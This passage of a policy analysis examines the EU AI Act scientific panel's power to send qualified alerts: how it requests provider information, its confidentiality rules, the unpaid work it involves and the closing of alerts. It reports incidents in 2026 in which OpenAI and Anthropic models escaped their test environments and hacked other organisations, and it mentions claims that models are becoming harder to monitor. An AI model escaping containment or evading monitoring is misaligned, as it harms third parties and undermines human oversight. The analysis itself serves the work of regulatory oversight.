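The Commission assesses the model against the criteria in Annex XIII. The model's size and training computation count against designation, while its programming ability, autonomy and number of business users count in favour. The company objects that the model is well below the threshold, but this objection is weak because Article 51(1)(b) exists partly to cover such models. The company also points to the model's safety filters. Under the guidelines, that argument fails for notified models because a provider that has reduced a risk must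 still keep assessing it, and the same reasoning would presumably apply here.

The Commission designates the model on its own initiative and mentions the alert as one source of evidence. The company's duties under Article 55 begin when it receives the decision. Six months later, the company can ask for a reassessment. Its best argument might be that newer models have overtaken its own, because under the guidelines the standard for "most advanced" rises as AI improves.

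## Has the panel used the power, and what limits it?

No public source reports that the scientific panel has sent a qualified alert. Since October 2026 the panel has helped the Commission with questions for AI companies, which the Commission has sent under its own powers. The rules on information, pay and closing alerts could discourage members from using the power, although most have a sensible purpose.

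### The year without enforcement powers

Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until August 2026. The Commission therefore planned to rely on alerts in the meantime. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that this interim mechanism was key to getting companies to adopt a voluntary code of practice. Presumably, outside scientists could still have reported the models of a company that refused to sign.

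The alert system could not work without a panel, and the Commission appointed the members only two months before its own powers began. Appointing them earlier might not have helped much, because Article 90 also did not apply until August 2026. Scientists could have written to the AI Office at any time, but an ordinary letter does not oblige the office to decide anything within two weeks.

### The incidents of summer 2026 and the first requests for information

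In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 31 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026).

The Commission gained its enforcement powers two days later. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Fortune reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and that the Commission had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in the industry.

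Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, told Euractiv in an interview for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the first formal requests for information, of 24 August, went to only some developers of the most advanced models because the Commission had already been in close contact with others. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

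Nothing suggests that an alert prompted these requests. The Commission already knew about the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had reported it to the AI Office.

The Commission then turned to the incidents themselves. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. Citing the same report, Constantin (2026) writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including about claims that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a news report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

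### What the panel has done

Virkkunen opened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October. The European Commission lists the meeting's topics as models escaping human control, "monitorability" (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems.

After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). The two companies had to say in which cases their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The Commission does not say which of these questions came from the panel.

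Uuk also reports that the panel's chair and vice-chair discussed cooperation with the Advisory Forum on 16 November, and that panel leaders did the same at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November.

On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting and met in person for the first time. The AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions and the subjects on which it needs scientific advice, and invited them to suggest topics of their own. They then discussed the scope of the panel's initial work in five areas:

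- evaluations of models;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

Contributing questions is much easier than adopting an alert because it doesn't need a vote of 31 members, and the answers may reach the AI Office sooner. But the AI Office decides which companies to question and which of the panel's suggestions to use. An alert lets the panel raise a model that the office has not asked about.

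### Why the absence of a public alert is weak evidence

The panel could issue an alert without the public knowing. Article 12 of the European Commission's implementing regulation requires publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not mention alerts. One could argue that an alert is a kind of opinion, since alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's tasks under Article 68(3) of the Act. Even then, Article 12 exempts anything that would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union", and a detailed warning about a dangerous model could easily fall under one of these exceptions.

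Members cannot freely publish the warning themselves. Article 13 requires them to keep confidential information from their panel work secret, and the Commission can dismiss them if they do not. The article does not specify whether the existence of an alert is confidential, but a careful member would probably assume it is.

The member states might not hear of an alert either. The AI Office must inform the AI Board before it launches a measure, but it doesn't have to do so if it closes the alert. By contrast, Article 16 requires the AI Office to report regularly to the Board on the panel's requests for provider information and on what the Office decided.

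There are still reasons to think the panel has not sent an alert. It was still discussing the scope of its initial work on 23 November, less than four months after the power began. An alert about the summer's incidents would have added little, since the Commission already knew about them and was questioning the companies. The panel may have sent a confidential alert about some other model, particularly if the AI Office closed that alert.

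### Getting information from a provider

Panel members cannot themselves demand a provider's documents, such as internal test results or records of training computation. Under Articles 15 to 17 of the implementing regulation, the procedure for asking the Commission to do so is as follows:

1. A member whom the secretariat has appointed as rapporteur for a task drafts a request. At least a third of the panel's members, 20 of 60, must authorise it.
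2. The request must show that the rapporteur cannot carry out the task without the information, and that it asks for no more than the task requires.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete request to assess whether it is necessary and proportionate. If the office refuses, it must give reasons.
4. If the office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to request the information from the provider.
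5. Before seeing the answer, the rapporteur must promise to use it only for the stated purpose and explain how to keep it confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

It is unclear whether members drafting an alert on their own initiative can use this procedure. Article 7 lets them start work on an alert at any time, but Article 15 reserves the requests for an appointed rapporteur, which these members do not have.

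The drafters of an alert can probably use the procedure for requesting documents once one of them becomes rapporteur. It is open for any of the panel's tasks under Article 68(3) of the AI Act, which include alerts, and Article 7 of the implementing regulation refers to "qualified alerts" or "other tasks" of the panel. Members can express interest in being appointed, but the Commission may appoint a rapporteur and does not have to. The implementing regulation is inconsistent about who makes the appointment, naming the Commission in Article 7 and the secretariat in Article 15. This makes little difference to the panel's independence, because Commission staff run the secretariat. Either way, the drafters need the Commission's cooperation before they can request the documents.

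The second step is awkward for alerts too. An alert requires only a reason to suspect a problem, so the AI Office could reply that the panel can already send one without the documents. If the Office applied that argument as a general rule, the procedure would be almost useless for alerts. It would be more sensible to ask whether the panel could write a well-reasoned alert without the documents.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people, may see the provider's answer, and only for a limited time. If the case for an alert depended on that answer, at least 28 other members who had not read it would have to vote for the alert.

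These restrictions protect companies from real harm. A provider's documents could reveal how it trained its model or where its security is weak, and sharing them with 60 people at dozens of institutions would increase the risk of a leak. Requiring the support of 20 members is not unreasonable either, because a draft that cannot attract 20 supporters at this stage is unlikely to win 31 votes later.

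The panel can also skip the procedure by sending an alert based on public information and its members' own tests, and leaving the Commission to obtain the documents under Article 91. This works well if the evidence is strong from the outset, but less well if a danger only shows up in a provider's internal records, because the panel may not have enough evidence to justify an alert.

### Unpaid work

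Members who start an alert themselves get no fee under Article 9. The Commission reimburses only travel and, in some cases, subsistence costs, within its budget. The article does not mention the cost of testing a model, which can include computing time and fees for using the model.

Most panel members have jobs in academia or elsewhere, so they would have to investigate a model in their spare time or persuade their employer that the work counts as research. Alerts are therefore more likely to come from members whose institutions already test advanced models. Fields with less funding for such tests might produce fewer alerts, even if the risks there were just as serious.

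The Commission has a reason to control which work it pays for, because if members could claim fees for any draft they wrote, the cost would be hard to predict and some might start work on weak cases. Giving the panel a small annual budget to allocate by vote would deal with both problems. Under the current rules, the AI Office could also request work on a model that worries panel members, which would entitle the rapporteur and contributors to a fee. But members would depend on the office to agree that the model deserved attention.

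### Closing an alert without reasons

Article 19 does not require the AI Office to explain why it has closed an alert, even though the same regulation requires reasons when the office refuses the panel's request for information or a national authority's request for the panel's help. An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel, whereas an information request needs only a third.

General EU law may fill part of the gap. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions, but this duty is part of a person's right to good administration, so an advisory panel probably could not rely on it when the Commission declines to investigate someone else.

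An alert can damage a provider's reputation or share price even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. This is a good argument against always publishing the AI Office's reasoning, but it hardly justifies withholding that reasoning from the panel, whose members have signed confidentiality declarations and already know what the alert contains. A short explanation through the secure interface would help them see whether they had made a mistake, needed better evidence or had raised something the office was already investigating.

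No rule prevents the panel from sending a new alert with better evidence. The panel could also use a public hearing under Article 7(5) on a general danger, such as models that escape their test environments, to put pressure on the Commission without accusing a particular company.

The Commission can still act on its own initiative after closing an alert, and its requests for information since August show that it is willing to do so. The panel cannot force the Commission to investigate or even to give an explanation, which matters mainly when the two disagree about whether a danger is serious.

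### Do the rules reach models that are still in testing?

The incidents also started a wider dispute about whether the AI Act is strong enough. On 9 October, the day of the panel's special meeting, Virkkunen called the rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The EU argues that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or even bans, Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

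Constantin reports that some lawyers doubt the rules cover the summer's incidents, because both happened during tests and the Act exempts research. The Act's definition of a GPAI model leaves out research models that are not yet on the market. That exclusion would limit the panel as well as the Commission, because Article 90 covers GPAI models. If an unreleased model falls outside the definition, the panel cannot send an alert about it, even if it is dangerous.

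The exemption is probably narrower than this argument suggests. It does not help a company whose model is already on the market, even if the incident occurred in a private test. At least one of the Act's duties, notifying the Commission of a model that will have high-impact capabilities, can also arise before release, which would be strange if the law ignored every model still in development. But a duty to notify is much less demanding than a duty to keep a model contained, and the text of the definition supports the lawyers' reading for a model that the company uses only internally. The EU courts may eventually have to settle the question.

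The panel could avoid the problem in some cases by writing its alert about a related model that has already been released. If an unreleased model broke out of a test, and the released model showed the same tendency in tests, the incident would be useful evidence that the released model poses a concrete risk. This would not work for a company's first model of a new kind.

### Reporting incidents and checking providers' claims

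One panel member, Herbosch, has publicly criticised the rules on reporting. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta observe in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts, and that governments are demanding change.

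Alerts could fill some of these gaps, because the panel can warn of a risk even if the provider did not have to report it. But panel members must first learn of the incident. Outsiders can test a released model, but a model's escape inside a company's own network may leave no public trace. Whistleblower tips go to the authorities, and the implementing regulation does not require the AI Office to share them or companies' incident reports with the panel. Sharing both with a rapporteur, under the same confidentiality rules as other provider information, would make the alert power considerably more useful.

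Critics have also questioned how quickly the Commission enforces the Act and whether it has enough staff, as Uuk (2026) noted in October in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. In November, an open letter to the European Council, made up of the member states' heads of government, called for full enforcement. According to Uuk, its backers were three non-profit organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

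According to the letter, AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. The Commission was more cautious and was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether the incidents had affected the EU. Demanding a particular penalty for the incidents would be premature until the Commission has the answers, but an evaluation could help establish the facts.

The letter's other main request, which affects the panel more directly, is for the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about training computation and test results. The letter's backers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Panel members with the right expertise could check published figures without anyone's permission, but to check unpublished ones they would need the AI Office to obtain the records for them or the Commission to appoint them to an evaluation.
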